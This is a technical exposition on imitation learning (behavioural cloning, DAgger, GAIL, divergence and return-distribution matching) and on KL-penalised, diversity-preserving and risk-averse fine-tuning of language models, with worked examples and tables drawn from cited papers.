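No efficient algorithm is likely to find the best policy in every case, because the problem is NP-hard even when the environment is known. Mutti and colleagues prove this by a chain of reductions from 3SAT, a standard hard problem about logical formulas. Route planning shows the difficulty more directly. If the states are cities, the actions are roads, and the agent gets as many visits as there are cities, an episode reaches the maximum entropy only by visiting every city exactly once. Deciding whether such a route exists is a classic NP-complete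 problem. The many-episode version is easier because different episodes can cover different cities.

Learning adds less difficulty than planning. *Convex Reinforcement Learning in Finite Trials* shows that if the objective is known and a planner could solve each estimated problem exactly, the total loss over $K$ episodes would grow at most as $T^2S\sqrt{AK}$, up to logarithmic factors. For practical use, Mutti and colleagues suggest remembering only the last few states, keeping a fading record of visits, using a recurrent neural network, or searching ahead in a simulator.

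Their experiments use tiny environments in which exact planning is possible. In one with three states in a row and nine steps, the best policy goes straight through the middle state to the other side. It only needs to remember two states to do this, and it achieved the best possible trajectory every time. The best stationary policy chose its direction at random in the middle state and often did worse. In a river-swimming task with ten steps, both policies reached the far state equally well, but only the one with memory then evened out its visits to the earlier states. In this task, any memory shorter than the whole episode loses some entropy.

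*Challenging Common Assumptions* repeats the comparison for other aims, with 1,000 runs each. In a 12-step imitation task, the expert spends a third of its time in one state and two thirds in the other. The policy optimised for a single episode matched these shares in every run, while the policy optimised for many episodes sometimes missed them. In a five-step investment task scored by CVaR at level 0.4, the policy with memory could respond to earlier gains and losses and did significantly better. These examples show that the mismatch exists for several aims, but the researchers chose them to be as simple as possible, so they do not show how large it is in realistic problems.

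With several episodes, the best policy depends on whether the agent can use information from the other episodes. If it runs them one after another and remembers them all, they amount to one long episode, so a deterministic policy is again enough. The same holds for robots that work in parallel and share what they see. Identical robots that cannot communicate may need a random policy. For example, if two of them make one visit each and follow the same deterministic policy, both go to the same place and their pooled entropy is 0. If each flips a coin to choose between two places, the mean pooled entropy is 0.35.

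## Imitation as matching an expert's distribution

A designer who cannot write down a reward can often record someone who does the task well. How the learner should use the recordings depends on what it is meant to match. The simplest target is the expert's action in each state. Another is the expert's occupancy measure, which gives imitation a convex objective. A third is the expert's return distribution, which also reflects the expert's attitude to risk.

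Matching an expert's occupancy measure does not guarantee matching its return distribution. In the Low–High example, the beginner who flips coins has the same occupancy measure as the compensating instructor, but the instructor always gets a return of 1, while the beginner's return varies.

### Behavioural cloning and compounding error

Behavioural cloning uses ordinary supervised learning to fit a policy that predicts the expert's action from the state. It needs no simulator and no further help from the expert, but the recordings of the expert cover only states that the expert visits. After a mistake, the learner may be in a state it has never seen, where more mistakes are likely.

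Suppose each step on course gives a reward of 1, and the learner has a 0.001 probability per step of leaving the course permanently. It loses an average of 4.9 in reward over a 100-step episode and 368 over a 1,000-step episode. For $H$ steps and an error rate $\epsilon$ much smaller than $1/H$, the average loss is about $\epsilon H^2/2$.

Stéphane Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger in 2011 to address this. The learner runs its own policy, the expert labels the states it reached with the right action, and the learner retrains on all the data. If the expert could always recover from a single mistake with at most $\mu$ of added loss, an error rate of $\epsilon$ on these states adds at most $\mu\epsilon H$ to the total loss. With $\mu = 2$, the added loss is at most 2, compared with 368 before.

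For years, theory therefore favoured interactive methods, although most practitioners kept using behaviour cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that much of the gap in guarantees came from the analysis. They measure the share of episodes in which the learner and expert disagree at least once. Two deterministic policies behave identically until they first disagree, so this share is the same whichever policy is acting.

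For example, let the learner choose among 1,000 candidate policies, one of which is the expert's. A candidate that disagrees with the expert in at least 5% of episodes has a chance of at most $0.95^{200}$, or about 0.000035, of agreeing throughout 200 recordings. The chance that any such candidate survives is below 4%. Otherwise the learner loses at most 5% of the largest possible return, however long the episodes are. (An error rate of 0.001 per step means a disagreement in 63% of 1,000-step episodes, so a few recordings of that length would usually expose it.)

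The general bound covers cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises the learner by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action. For a deterministic expert, $n$ recordings and a set $\Pi$ of candidates, the loss is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

$$\frac{8R \ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $R$ is the largest possible return. The horizon appears only through $R$, so if every step can pay up to 1, the loss grows linearly with $H$. No method can improve on this rate for all sets of candidates, even with an interactive expert.

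The result requires that the candidate policies include the expert's and that their number does not grow with the horizon. If the learner needs a separate rule for each step, the quadratic growth reappears and DAgger can help. If the expert's policy is stochastic, the loss falls only as $1/\sqrt n$. Foster and colleagues found that longer episodes did not make clones worse on a simulated walker or the video game Beamrider, with returns rescaled to the same range. Clones did get worse with length in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences require a more complex expert.

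These comparisons count whole episodes, but an interactive expert can label single states. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, prove that labeling single states interactively is cheaper if a requested label costs much less than $R/\mu$ times as much as a recorded one. With a largest return of 1,000 and $\mu = 10$, $R/\mu$ is 100. In tests on four simulated robots with episodes of 1,000 steps, the interactive method used half as many labels as cloning and did at least as well on several of the robots.

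Cloning is riskier when actions are continuous, because a learner can copy a button press exactly but not a steering angle. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that the error can grow exponentially with the horizon, even if the system damps disturbances by itself and both expert and learner are smooth and deterministic. The recordings may fit two different systems, and the corrections that stabilise one destabilise the other. In a simulation of such a system, ordinary cloning drifted so far that doing nothing was eventually better than any learned policy. The drift was smaller when the learner committed to four or eight actions at a time, a common practice in robotics called action chunking. Sufficiently varied recordings also limit the growth of errors.

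### Inverse reinforcement learning as occupancy matching

In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner infers a reward that explains the expert's behaviour, then trains on it. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) proves that these two steps together amount to matching the expert's occupancy measure, $d_E$.

Let $\mathcal{H}(d)$ be the discounted entropy of the action choices of the policy with occupancy $d$. The version of inverse reinforcement learning they study solves

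$$\min_r \Big\{ \max_{d\in\mathcal{K}} \big[\mathcal{H}(d) + r\cdot d\big] - r\cdot d_E \Big\}.$$

The maximum is what the best learner could achieve under the reward $r$, and the last term is what the expert earns. The chosen reward makes the gap as small as possible. The whole expression is concave in $d$ and linear in $r$, so the minimum and maximum can change places:

$$\max_{d\in\mathcal{K}} \min_r \big\{ \mathcal{H}(d) + r\cdot(d-d_E) \big\}.$$

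Now $r$ is chosen in response to $d$. If the learner visits some state-action pair more often than the expert does, a large enough negative reward there makes the expression arbitrarily low, and a large enough positive reward does the same for a pair it visits too rarely. The expression is therefore bounded below only when $d = d_E$, so the reward acts as a Lagrange multiplier for that constraint. Because the entropy is strictly concave, training on this reward with the entropy bonus leads only to $d_E$.

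Suppose the expert chooses L over R 70% of the time. With the entropy bonus, the optimal policy chooses L with odds $e^{r_L - r_R}$, so it matches the expert if the reward for L is higher by $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$.

Exact matching makes little sense with few recordings. In a large environment, they contain no examples of most state-action pairs, and an exact match would forbid the learner from ever visiting those pairs. Ho and Ermon therefore add a convex penalty $\psi$ on the costs, which are the negative rewards. The learner then minimises

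$$\psi^*(d-d_E) - \mathcal{H}(d),$$

where $\psi^*$ is the Fenchel conjugate of $\psi$. Each penalty gives a different way to measure the mismatch. For example, allowing only weighted sums of a few features, with a limit on the size of the weights, makes the learner match the expert's average features, such as speed and distance from the kerb. Older methods of this kind handle large problems, but the learner can ignore any difference that the features do not record.

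### The adversarial algorithm

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the algorithm that Ho and Ermon derived from this result, measures the mismatch with a classifier, or discriminator. Its output $D(s,a)$ estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the learner and not the expert. *Imitation Learning* (2021), a survey, describes the loop:

1. Run the current policy and record the state-action pairs.
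2. Improve the discriminator by a gradient step that raises the average of $\ln D$ on the learner's pairs plus the average of $\ln(1-D)$ on the expert's.
3. Use $-\ln D(s,a)$ as the reward and take a policy gradient step, limited in size and with an entropy bonus. Then repeat.

For fixed occupancies, the best discriminator is $D = d/(d+d_E)$. If the learner goes to L 90% of the time and the expert 50%, $D$ is 0.64 at L and 0.17 at R. The rewards, $-\log D$, are then 0.44 and 1.79, so the learner shifts towards R. Once the learner also goes to L 50% of the time, $D$ is 1/2 and the reward is 0.69 at both. This is again the game between a policy player and a cost player, with the discriminator setting the costs.

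GAIL needs no expert input beyond the recorded demonstrations, but it has to run many trial episodes. DAgger needs fewer episodes but requires continued access to the expert. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) recommends choosing between them based on these requirements. Trial and error is easy in a good simulator but can be dangerous on a physical robot.

### Three divergences and an expert with two habits

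With the best discriminator, and without the entropy bonus, GAIL minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint. Cloning minimises the forward divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{expert}\,\Vert\,\text{learner})$. For whole trajectories, the transition probabilities cancel:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_E\,\Vert\,P_\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{E} \sum_t \ln\frac{\pi_E(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

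The average is over the expert's states, which is why recordings are enough. In the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{learner}\,\Vert\,\text{expert})$, the average is over the learner's states, so the learner has to act and usually needs either an interactive expert or a discriminator. (*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models, where supervised fine-tuning corresponds to the forward divergence.)

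If the learner can copy the expert exactly, all three divergences are zero at the same policy. If it can't, minimizing them can give different policies. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) considers an expert who passes a tree on the left or the right with equal probability, and a learner whose steering angle follows a bell curve of fixed width. The learner can centre the curve on one side of the tree or on the tree itself. For illustration, suppose the expert goes left, straight on or right with probabilities 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49.

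| Learner's probabilities (left, straight, right) | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly left: 0.94, 0.05, 0.01 | 1.57 | 0.62 | 0.188 |
| Centred: 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 0.60 | 1.27 | 0.177 |

Forward KL heavily penalises a learner that almost never does something the expert often does, and the penalty is infinite if the learner never does it. It therefore favours the centred policy, which hits the tree half of the time. Reverse KL penalises actions that the expert avoids, so it favours a policy that keeps to one side.

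Sources disagree about Jensen–Shannon. Ke and colleagues group it with forward KL as a divergence that covers both modes, and in their experiments learners trained with it also steered between the expert's options. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) places GAIL nearer to reverse KL and suggests this helps it outperform cloning when data are scarce. Both descriptions can be right, because Jensen–Shannon lies between forward and reverse KL. In the table, it is slightly lower for the centred policy than for the left-side policy. If the centred policy hit the tree 60% of the time instead of 50%, Jensen–Shannon would be lower for the left-side policy, while forward KL would still be lower for the centred one.

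Committing to one of an expert's options is sensible when any of them would work, but it would poorly imitate a rock-paper-scissors player, whose strategy depends on mixing moves.

### Whether a reward can express imitation

For any deterministic policy, including an expert's, a reward that penalises every other action makes that policy the unique optimum, at least in the states it reaches. In this sense, the common claim that no reward can express imitation is false for a deterministic expert. Maximising this reward means minimising disagreements with the expert on the learner's own path, which is also DAgger's objective.

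Such a reward may not rank imperfect copies of the expert correctly. Suppose the expert always goes straight on at a junction, and three learners go straight on only half the time. The rest of the time, the first learner turns left, the second turns right, and the third turns left and right equally often. Their squared distances from the expert's action probabilities are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.375. Under any reward, the third learner's value is the average of the other two, so if the first two have equal value, the third cannot have a higher one, even though it is closer to the expert.

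If the expert is stochastic, no reward can make its policy the only optimal one, because always taking one of the expert's actions would be optimal too, as with rock, paper and scissors. An entropy bonus breaks the tie, as in the 70% example, but changes the objective. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that, with a strictly convex regulariser, each occupancy corresponds to one class of equivalent rewards.

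The reward that GAIL learns is less durable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an overview of the field, notes that the discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere at equilibrium. A new learner trained on that frozen reward would get 0.69 for every familiar state-action pair. Because the reward is positive, it would prolong the episode if it could. The reward flattens even when the expert is deterministic. A smooth measure of mismatch has zero gradient where the mismatch is zero, so the gradient stops being informative when the learner matches the expert, even if a good fixed reward exists.

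### Matching the return distribution

Matching the expert's occupancy guarantees the same mean return under every possible reward, but not the same risk. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, therefore train the learner to match the expert's whole return distribution in Wasserstein distance. A distance of at most $\epsilon$ keeps the mean within $\epsilon$ of the expert's and CVaR at level $\alpha$ within $\epsilon/\alpha$. For example, at $\alpha = 0.05$, a distance of 0.01 allows a CVaR error of up to 0.2.

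Their example of why memory is necessary has the same structure as the Low–High problem. The expert compensates and always gets a return of 1. A learner without memory picks B with probability $q$, so it gets 0 with probability $(1-q)/2$, 2 with probability $q/2$, and 1 otherwise. Half of its runs miss the expert's return by 1, so the distance is 0.5 for every $q$. An earlier method, *RAIL* (2017), added CVaR to adversarial imitation, but its policies also lacked this memory.

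Cloning the expert's full use of history would work in principle, but it can require a number of recordings that grows exponentially with the horizon. With 11 states and seven steps, 999,999 can be too few. Lazzati and Metelli show that the reward collected so far is all the learner has to remember. For each step, state and collected reward $y$, the copy uses the expert's average action probabilities:

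$$\pi_h(a\mid s,y) = \frac{\Pr_E(s_h=s,\; a_h=a,\; y_h=y)}{\Pr_E(s_h=s,\; y_h=y)}.$$

The copy and the expert start with the same joint distribution of state and collected reward. If their joint distributions match at one step, the formula gives both the same action frequencies for each pair of state and collected reward, so the distributions also match at the next step. The collected reward at the end is the return, so the copy and the expert have the same return distribution. The expert may have used other information about the past, but averaging over it does not change the return distribution. Rounding rewards to a grid with spacing $\theta$ keeps the table small and adds an error of at most $H\theta$.

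Both algorithms, RS-BC and RS-KT, assume that the designer knows the reward. RS-BC estimates the formula by counting, which amounts to cloning on the enlarged state. RS-KT also needs the transition probabilities. It records how often the expert obtained each return, then solves a linear programme for the policy on the enlarged state whose return distribution is closest to these frequencies. To reach a distance of $\epsilon$, RS-KT needs a number of recordings proportional to $H^2/\epsilon^2$, regardless of the number of states and actions. The bound for RS-BC grows as $H^6/\epsilon^3$ and also increases with the number of states and actions.

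RS-KT needs so few recordings because it is not designed to copy the expert's behaviour. It does not favour the expert's action over another that yields the same reward, so its behaviour may look quite different from the expert's.

Lazzati and Metelli tested the algorithms on 50 random problems with two states, two actions and five steps, in which the experts used memory. The table gives the average distance from the expert's return distribution. MIMIC-MD is an existing method that uses known transitions.

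| Method | 20 recordings | 300 recordings | 10,000 recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| RS-BC | 0.081 | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| RS-KT | 0.095 | 0.030 | 0.011 |
| Ordinary cloning | 0.099 | 0.072 | 0.068 |
| MIMIC-MD | 0.127 | 0.074 | 0.068 |

The last two stop improving because their policies cannot use the collected reward. When the experts had no memory of the collected reward, ordinary cloning was best, with a distance of 0.021 after 300 recordings against 0.026 for RS-BC. A coarse grid with a spacing of 0.5 kept RS-KT's distance above 0.1 even with 10,000 recordings.

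With 300 states, RS-BC's error was still 0.166 after 10,000 recordings, no better than after a few hundred. The linear programme was too slow to run at this size, so the researchers measured only the error in the estimated return distribution, which was 0.008. RS-KT's error would be at most about twice that, apart from rounding. These tests confirm the theory on random problems, but they do not show that the method captures how a human driver or trader deals with risk.

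If the reward is unknown, the learner can try to match the expert's return distribution under every possible reward at once. Lazzati and Metelli prove that a polynomial number of recordings of the expert is enough when the transitions are known, but leave open whether an efficient algorithm exists. Even a perfect match would not reveal the expert's utility function, so the learner could not predict how the expert would act in an environment with different gambles.

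### Flawed experts and experts who see more

All these guarantees compare the learner with the expert, who may perform badly. If a driver runs one red light in twenty, a perfect copy will too. Under reverse KL, a learner that cannot represent everything the expert does may drop a rare bad habit, but it will keep a common one because it selects habits by frequency regardless of quality.

To do better than the expert, the learner needs some information about the reward. Suppose the designer knows that delays and collisions are both bad, but not how bad. The learner can subtract the expert's delays and collisions from its own and minimise the larger of the two differences. This is one of the older feature-based objectives that Ho and Ermon discuss. If some policy has fewer delays and fewer collisions than the expert, the learner will beat the expert on both. If any reward is allowed, no learner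 can beat the expert under all of them, because for every reward under which the learner is better, the opposite reward makes it worse.

Matching an expert's distribution can also fail when the expert sees more than the learner. Suppose one of two doors is open each day, at random, and the expert hears on the radio which one. A learner without a radio can only match the expert by trying each door half of the time. It then visits each door as often as the expert does, but it picks the closed one on about half of the days. Even if a sign in the lobby showed which door was open, the learner would have no reason to read it, because the expert never does.

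Interaction helps here because the expert can tell a learner facing a closed door to turn round, advice that none of the recordings contain. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026) likewise reports that DAgger clearly improved on plain cloning when the expert had full information about the future, but hardly at all with two experts that lacked it. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds that corrections help only if they are accurate and cover the failures that matter.

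The missing radio also breaks the assumption that the learner's candidates include the expert's policy. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies this case, measuring error by the squared Hellinger distance between trajectory distributions, which is 0 for a perfect copy. If the best candidate has an error of 0.001, cloning over 100 steps may settle on one with an error on the order of 0.1, because the ratio between the two errors can grow in proportion to the number of steps. The recordings contain enough information to avoid this growth, but no method that adds up a separate loss for each step can avoid it in general, even with an interactive expert. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no polynomial-time algorithm can do much better for one simple class of sequence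 models.

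## Risk-sensitive and distributional objectives in language-model training

A language model is first trained by behavioural cloning to imitate text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers then usually fine-tune it with rewards. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the model receives the reward when the response is complete. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second model trained to predict which of two responses people prefer. For mathematics and code, a program can check the answer and give a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise.

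For each prompt $x$, the policy gives every possible response $y$ a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$, so fine-tuning means choosing a distribution over responses. Because the state contains everything written so far, the process is a tree, and a designer can replace the reward with its square root, or any other function of it, without enlarging the state.

### The KL penalty as a target distribution

Developers rarely maximise expected reward alone, because a model that moves far from its starting point may exploit errors in the reward model. The common objective subtracts a penalty for divergence from the starting model $\pi_0$. For a single prompt,

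$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

Putting both terms under one sum gives

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}} = \beta\ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities of $\pi^*$ sum to 1. Since $Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, maximising $J$ is the same as matching the target $\pi^*$.

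Suppose the starting model gives two responses equal probability, their rewards are 0 and 1, and $\beta = 1$. Then the target gives the better response a probability of $e/(1+e) \approx 0.73$.

| Probability of the better response | Expected reward | KL divergence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 |

The common objective is thus already nonlinear in the response distribution. It is concave, like the entropy objective for exploration, and its only optimum is a randomized policy, which is impossible under a fixed reward alone. Its maximum value, $\beta\ln\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta}]$, is also the certainty equivalent of the starting model's reward under a risk-seeking exponential utility.

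### Diversity and collapse

Researchers disagree about whether the penalty keeps a model's answers varied. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that it rules out collapse, because the target distribution gives a positive probability to every response the starting model could produce. Those probabilities are positive, but they can be tiny. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that with common settings the target distribution is concentrated on few answers, so even an algorithm that reached it exactly would collapse.

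They give two reasons, both of which follow from the ratio of two responses under the target:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)}\; e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}.$$

At $\beta = 0.001$, a reward difference of 0.01 between two responses multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If the rewards are equal, training leaves the ratio unchanged. For example, suppose the starting model solves a problem by one method 9% of the time, by another 1% of the time, and is wrong the other 90%. As $\beta$ falls, the target approaches 90% for the first method and 10% for the second, but the ratio between them is 9 to 1 at every $\beta$.

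GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the reward of good but rare responses until the target gives all good responses the same probability. In this example, the rarer method needs an extra reward of $\beta\ln 9$, which is 0.22 at $\beta = 0.1$. In their tests on language models and on a model that designs molecules, the change increased diversity without reducing quality. The extra reward depends on the starting model, so it does not carry over to another one.

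*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximizing expected reward, and treats the KL penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. Its method divides each reward by the current probability of the outcome. If these scaled rewards stay fixed during an update, the update follows the gradient of $\sum_y r(y)\ln\pi(y)$. This sum is highest when probabilities are proportional to rewards, so two correct answers become equally likely, however rare one of them was at first. But an answer with half the best reward also gets half the best answer's probability, so many mediocre answers can together leave little probability for a good one.

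In *FlowRL*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) use a related approach, reward-distribution matching, which trains a model to match the starting model times $e^{15r}$. Apart from some rescaling of rewards and response lengths, this target is $\pi^*$ with $\beta = 1/15$. They report average improvements on six mathematics benchmarks of 5.1% over PPO, a standard policy gradient algorithm, and 10.0% over GRPO, a simpler one that compares each response with others to the same prompt. Since the form of the target is not new, the gains probably come from the strength of the penalty, the rescaling or the training loss.

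*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) objects that FlowRL still minimises reverse KL and therefore tends to settle on one kind of answer. As in imitation learning, this tendency matters only if the model fails to match the target distribution exactly, either because it cannot represent the target or because training stops early.

Replacing the penalty itself with forward KL does change the target. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) started from a model that wrote database queries in five styles and sampled 32 answers per question. After GRPO with the usual penalty, most answers were in a single style, while a forward penalty preserved much more variety. GX-Chen and colleagues warn that the target under a forward penalty can also be concentrated. Both findings are consistent with the two-response example with $\beta = 0.1$, where the worse response keeps a probability of 4.8% under a forward penalty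 and 0.005% under the usual one. Responses with equal rewards keep their original proportions under either penalty. If the five styles were equally accurate, the usual target would have kept all five, so the collapse came from small differences in reward or from training that did not reach the target.

In the experiments in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), diversity kept falling without the penalty. The penalty preserved some diversity but reduced training accuracy, a tradeoff that was worthwhile only if the starting model was already capable.

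These arguments concern reinforcement learning, but much of the loss of diversity may happen before it. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning, across 15 tasks and 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The table gives the average change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

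| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning trained Think to imitate worked answers from only two other models, which probably explains its large loss of diversity. The reinforcement learning stage had no KL penalty, yet it removed little diversity on average, with some exceptions. On a set of school mathematics problems, for example, it reduced Instruct's diversity by 37% of the base model's level.

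Some of the loss in diversity is desirable because it comes from having less variety among wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83% of the drop remained on an instruction-following test but only 38% on a programming test. Greater diversity can also accompany lower quality. In creative writing, the version trained only by reinforcement learning kept almost all of the base model's diversity but wrote stories no better than the base model's, while judges preferred the stories of Think and Instruct more than 97% of the time.

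### Three sources of risk

A reward can be low because the model sampled a poor response by chance, because the prompt was hard, or because the reward does not reflect what the people concerned value. Risk-averse training means something different in each case. If a model's responses score 1 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise, their CVaR at level 0.1, the average of the worst tenth, is 0.

| Where the zeros fall | CVaR over responses, averaged over prompts | CVaR over prompts' mean scores | CVaR over raters' mean scores |
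|---|---|---|---|
| On one response in ten to every prompt | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| On every response to one prompt in ten | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| On every response, from one rater in ten | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

The remedies also differ. The first model should sample with less randomness, the second needs more training on the prompts it handles poorly, and the third needs either different responses or a decision about whose judgement counts.

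In the first two cases, risk aversion does not change the ideal model. If a response always gets the same reward, the only randomness once the prompt is known comes from the model's own sampling. A model that always gave the best response to every prompt would therefore maximise the mean and every CVaR at once. Risk aversion matters because real models fall short of this ideal, whether through the KL penalty, limited capacity or unfinished training, and so must trade off reward in some cases against reward in others. When people disagree about values, risk aversion can change the ideal itself, because even an ideal model cannot satisfy everyone.

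### Training on the worst cases

In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) add CVaR to RLHF by updating the model only on the lowest-scoring responses in each batch. They start with the full batch and gradually reduce the share of responses they use, following Greenberg and colleagues' remedy for blindness to success.

In their main tests, GPT-2, a 117-million-parameter model, had to complete film reviews positively and continue online comments without toxicity. Classifiers scored its responses to the most negative or toxic prompts, and higher scores are better.

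| Task | Supervised fine-tuning | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | −2.47 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Wikipedia comments | 0.53 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| Toxic web text | 1.15 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

Perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns lower probability to good reference text, rose from 44.3 to 47.4 on the reviews. With the larger GPT-J, the review score improved from −1.51 to −1.11 in a single training run. Average return during training was lower than under ordinary RLHF, which Chaudhary and colleagues attribute to fewer high-scoring responses in each batch. On test prompts, however, they found that the risk-averse model scored better than the ordinary one across the whole range.

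The batch mixes responses to different prompts, so the method mostly shifts the emphasis of training to hard prompts. The scores in the table are also averages over hard prompts, so they do not measure how often the model gives a terrible response to an ordinary prompt.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, instead take CVaR over the responses to each prompt. A single model receives the risk level α as an input, so a user can choose how cautious it is. They trained the model at five levels from 0.1 to 0.9 and tested it at levels in between. Most results are for Pythia-70M, which is even smaller than GPT-2. The baselines are trained with the method of Chaudhary and colleagues at a fixed risk level. The next table gives the CVaR of the reward at two test levels. The safety task is to avoid harmful answers.

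| Model | Reviews, α = 0.2 | Reviews, α = 0.8 | Safety, α = 0.2 | Safety, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only at 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Trained only at 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.89 | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Separate model for each test level | 0.68 | 0.91 | 8.58 | 9.21 |
| One adjustable model | 0.67 | 0.90 | 8.54 | 9.19 |

The adjustable model performs nearly as well as a set of separate models, with about 1% more parameters and 8% more training time. Describing the desired caution in the prompt of an untrained model works badly, giving a safety score of 0.98 at level 0.2. On reviews, the cautious model trained at level 0.1 does about 0.1 worse at level 0.8, although results vary by about 0.25 between training runs. On safety, caution reduces performance very little, so a designer could train one strict model instead of an adjustable one.

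Liu and colleagues apply CVaR to the reward after subtracting the KL penalty, $r - \beta\ln(\pi/\pi_0)$. The ideal policy under this objective is the ordinary RLHF policy $\pi^*$, whatever the risk level, because $\pi^*$ makes the penalised reward the same for every response. For example, suppose two responses have rewards 1 and 0, $\pi_0$ gives each a probability of 0.5, and $\beta=1$. Then $\pi^*$ gives them probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27, and their penalised rewards are $1-\ln(0.73/0.5) = 0.62$ and $0-\ln(0.27/0.5) = 0.62$. The CVaR of a constant equals its mean at every risk level. No other policy can do better, since CVaR never exceeds the mean and $\pi^*$ already maximises the mean. If changing the risk level changes the trained model's behaviour, either the model cannot represent $\pi^*$ or training has not finished.

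Applying CVaR only to the reward and subtracting the penalty afterwards avoids this. At level 1/2, the optimal probability of the better response then rises from 0.73 to 0.88.

Both papers present CVaR as protection against rare but severe outputs, but the levels they use are not very strict. A harmful response with a probability of 1 in 10,000 makes up only a thousandth of the worst tenth of responses, so the average over that tenth mostly reflects mediocre responses unless the harmful one has an extremely low reward. The evidence also comes largely from the same kinds of automatic scores that the models were trained to raise. Liu and colleagues also used a separate language model as a judge, and its judgments broadly agreed with the scores, but they acknowledge the lack of human evaluation. It remains untested whether risk-averse training prevents serious harm in long conversations or when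 a model acts through software tools.

### Errors in human comparisons

CVaR at level $\alpha$ can give a bad outcome up to $1/\alpha$ times its normal weight, so it can magnify errors in the reward by up to 20 times when $\alpha = 0.05$.

Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study an adversary who reverses up to $C$ of the human comparisons. Their algorithm gives less weight to comparisons about poorly understood features, where a false label does the most damage. For known transition probabilities, they prove that the total loss over $K$ episodes grows roughly as

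$$\sqrt{K/\alpha} + C/\alpha,$$

leaving out factors for the number of features and the informativeness of comparisons. Halving α therefore raises the first term by 41% but doubles the cost of each false label.

The experiments used a synthetic problem with two steps and nine options, not a language model. With 20 reversed labels in 6,000 episodes and α = 0.2, the method's total loss was about 2,600 to 2,700, compared with 5,400 to 5,500 for a version that weighted all comparisons equally. An algorithm that did not account for corruption sometimes lost even less, because it was less cautious about the reward. But with 80 reversed labels, its range of plausible rewards excluded the true one at some point in every trial. On this problem, the method offers a guarantee against bad cases more than an improvement in typical ones.

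### Disagreement about values

Raters' comparisons can conflict even when they are honest. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan et al., 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgements but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity. An ordinary reward model combines these judgements into one number.

Fine-tuning can then magnify a small majority. Suppose 60% of raters approve of one response and 40% of another, the rewards are 0.6 and 0.4, and the starting model is equally likely to give either response. At $\beta = 0.05$, the trained model gives the first response 98% of the time. Karouzos and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chakraborty and colleagues in which training on a single reward made majority preferences dominate almost completely.

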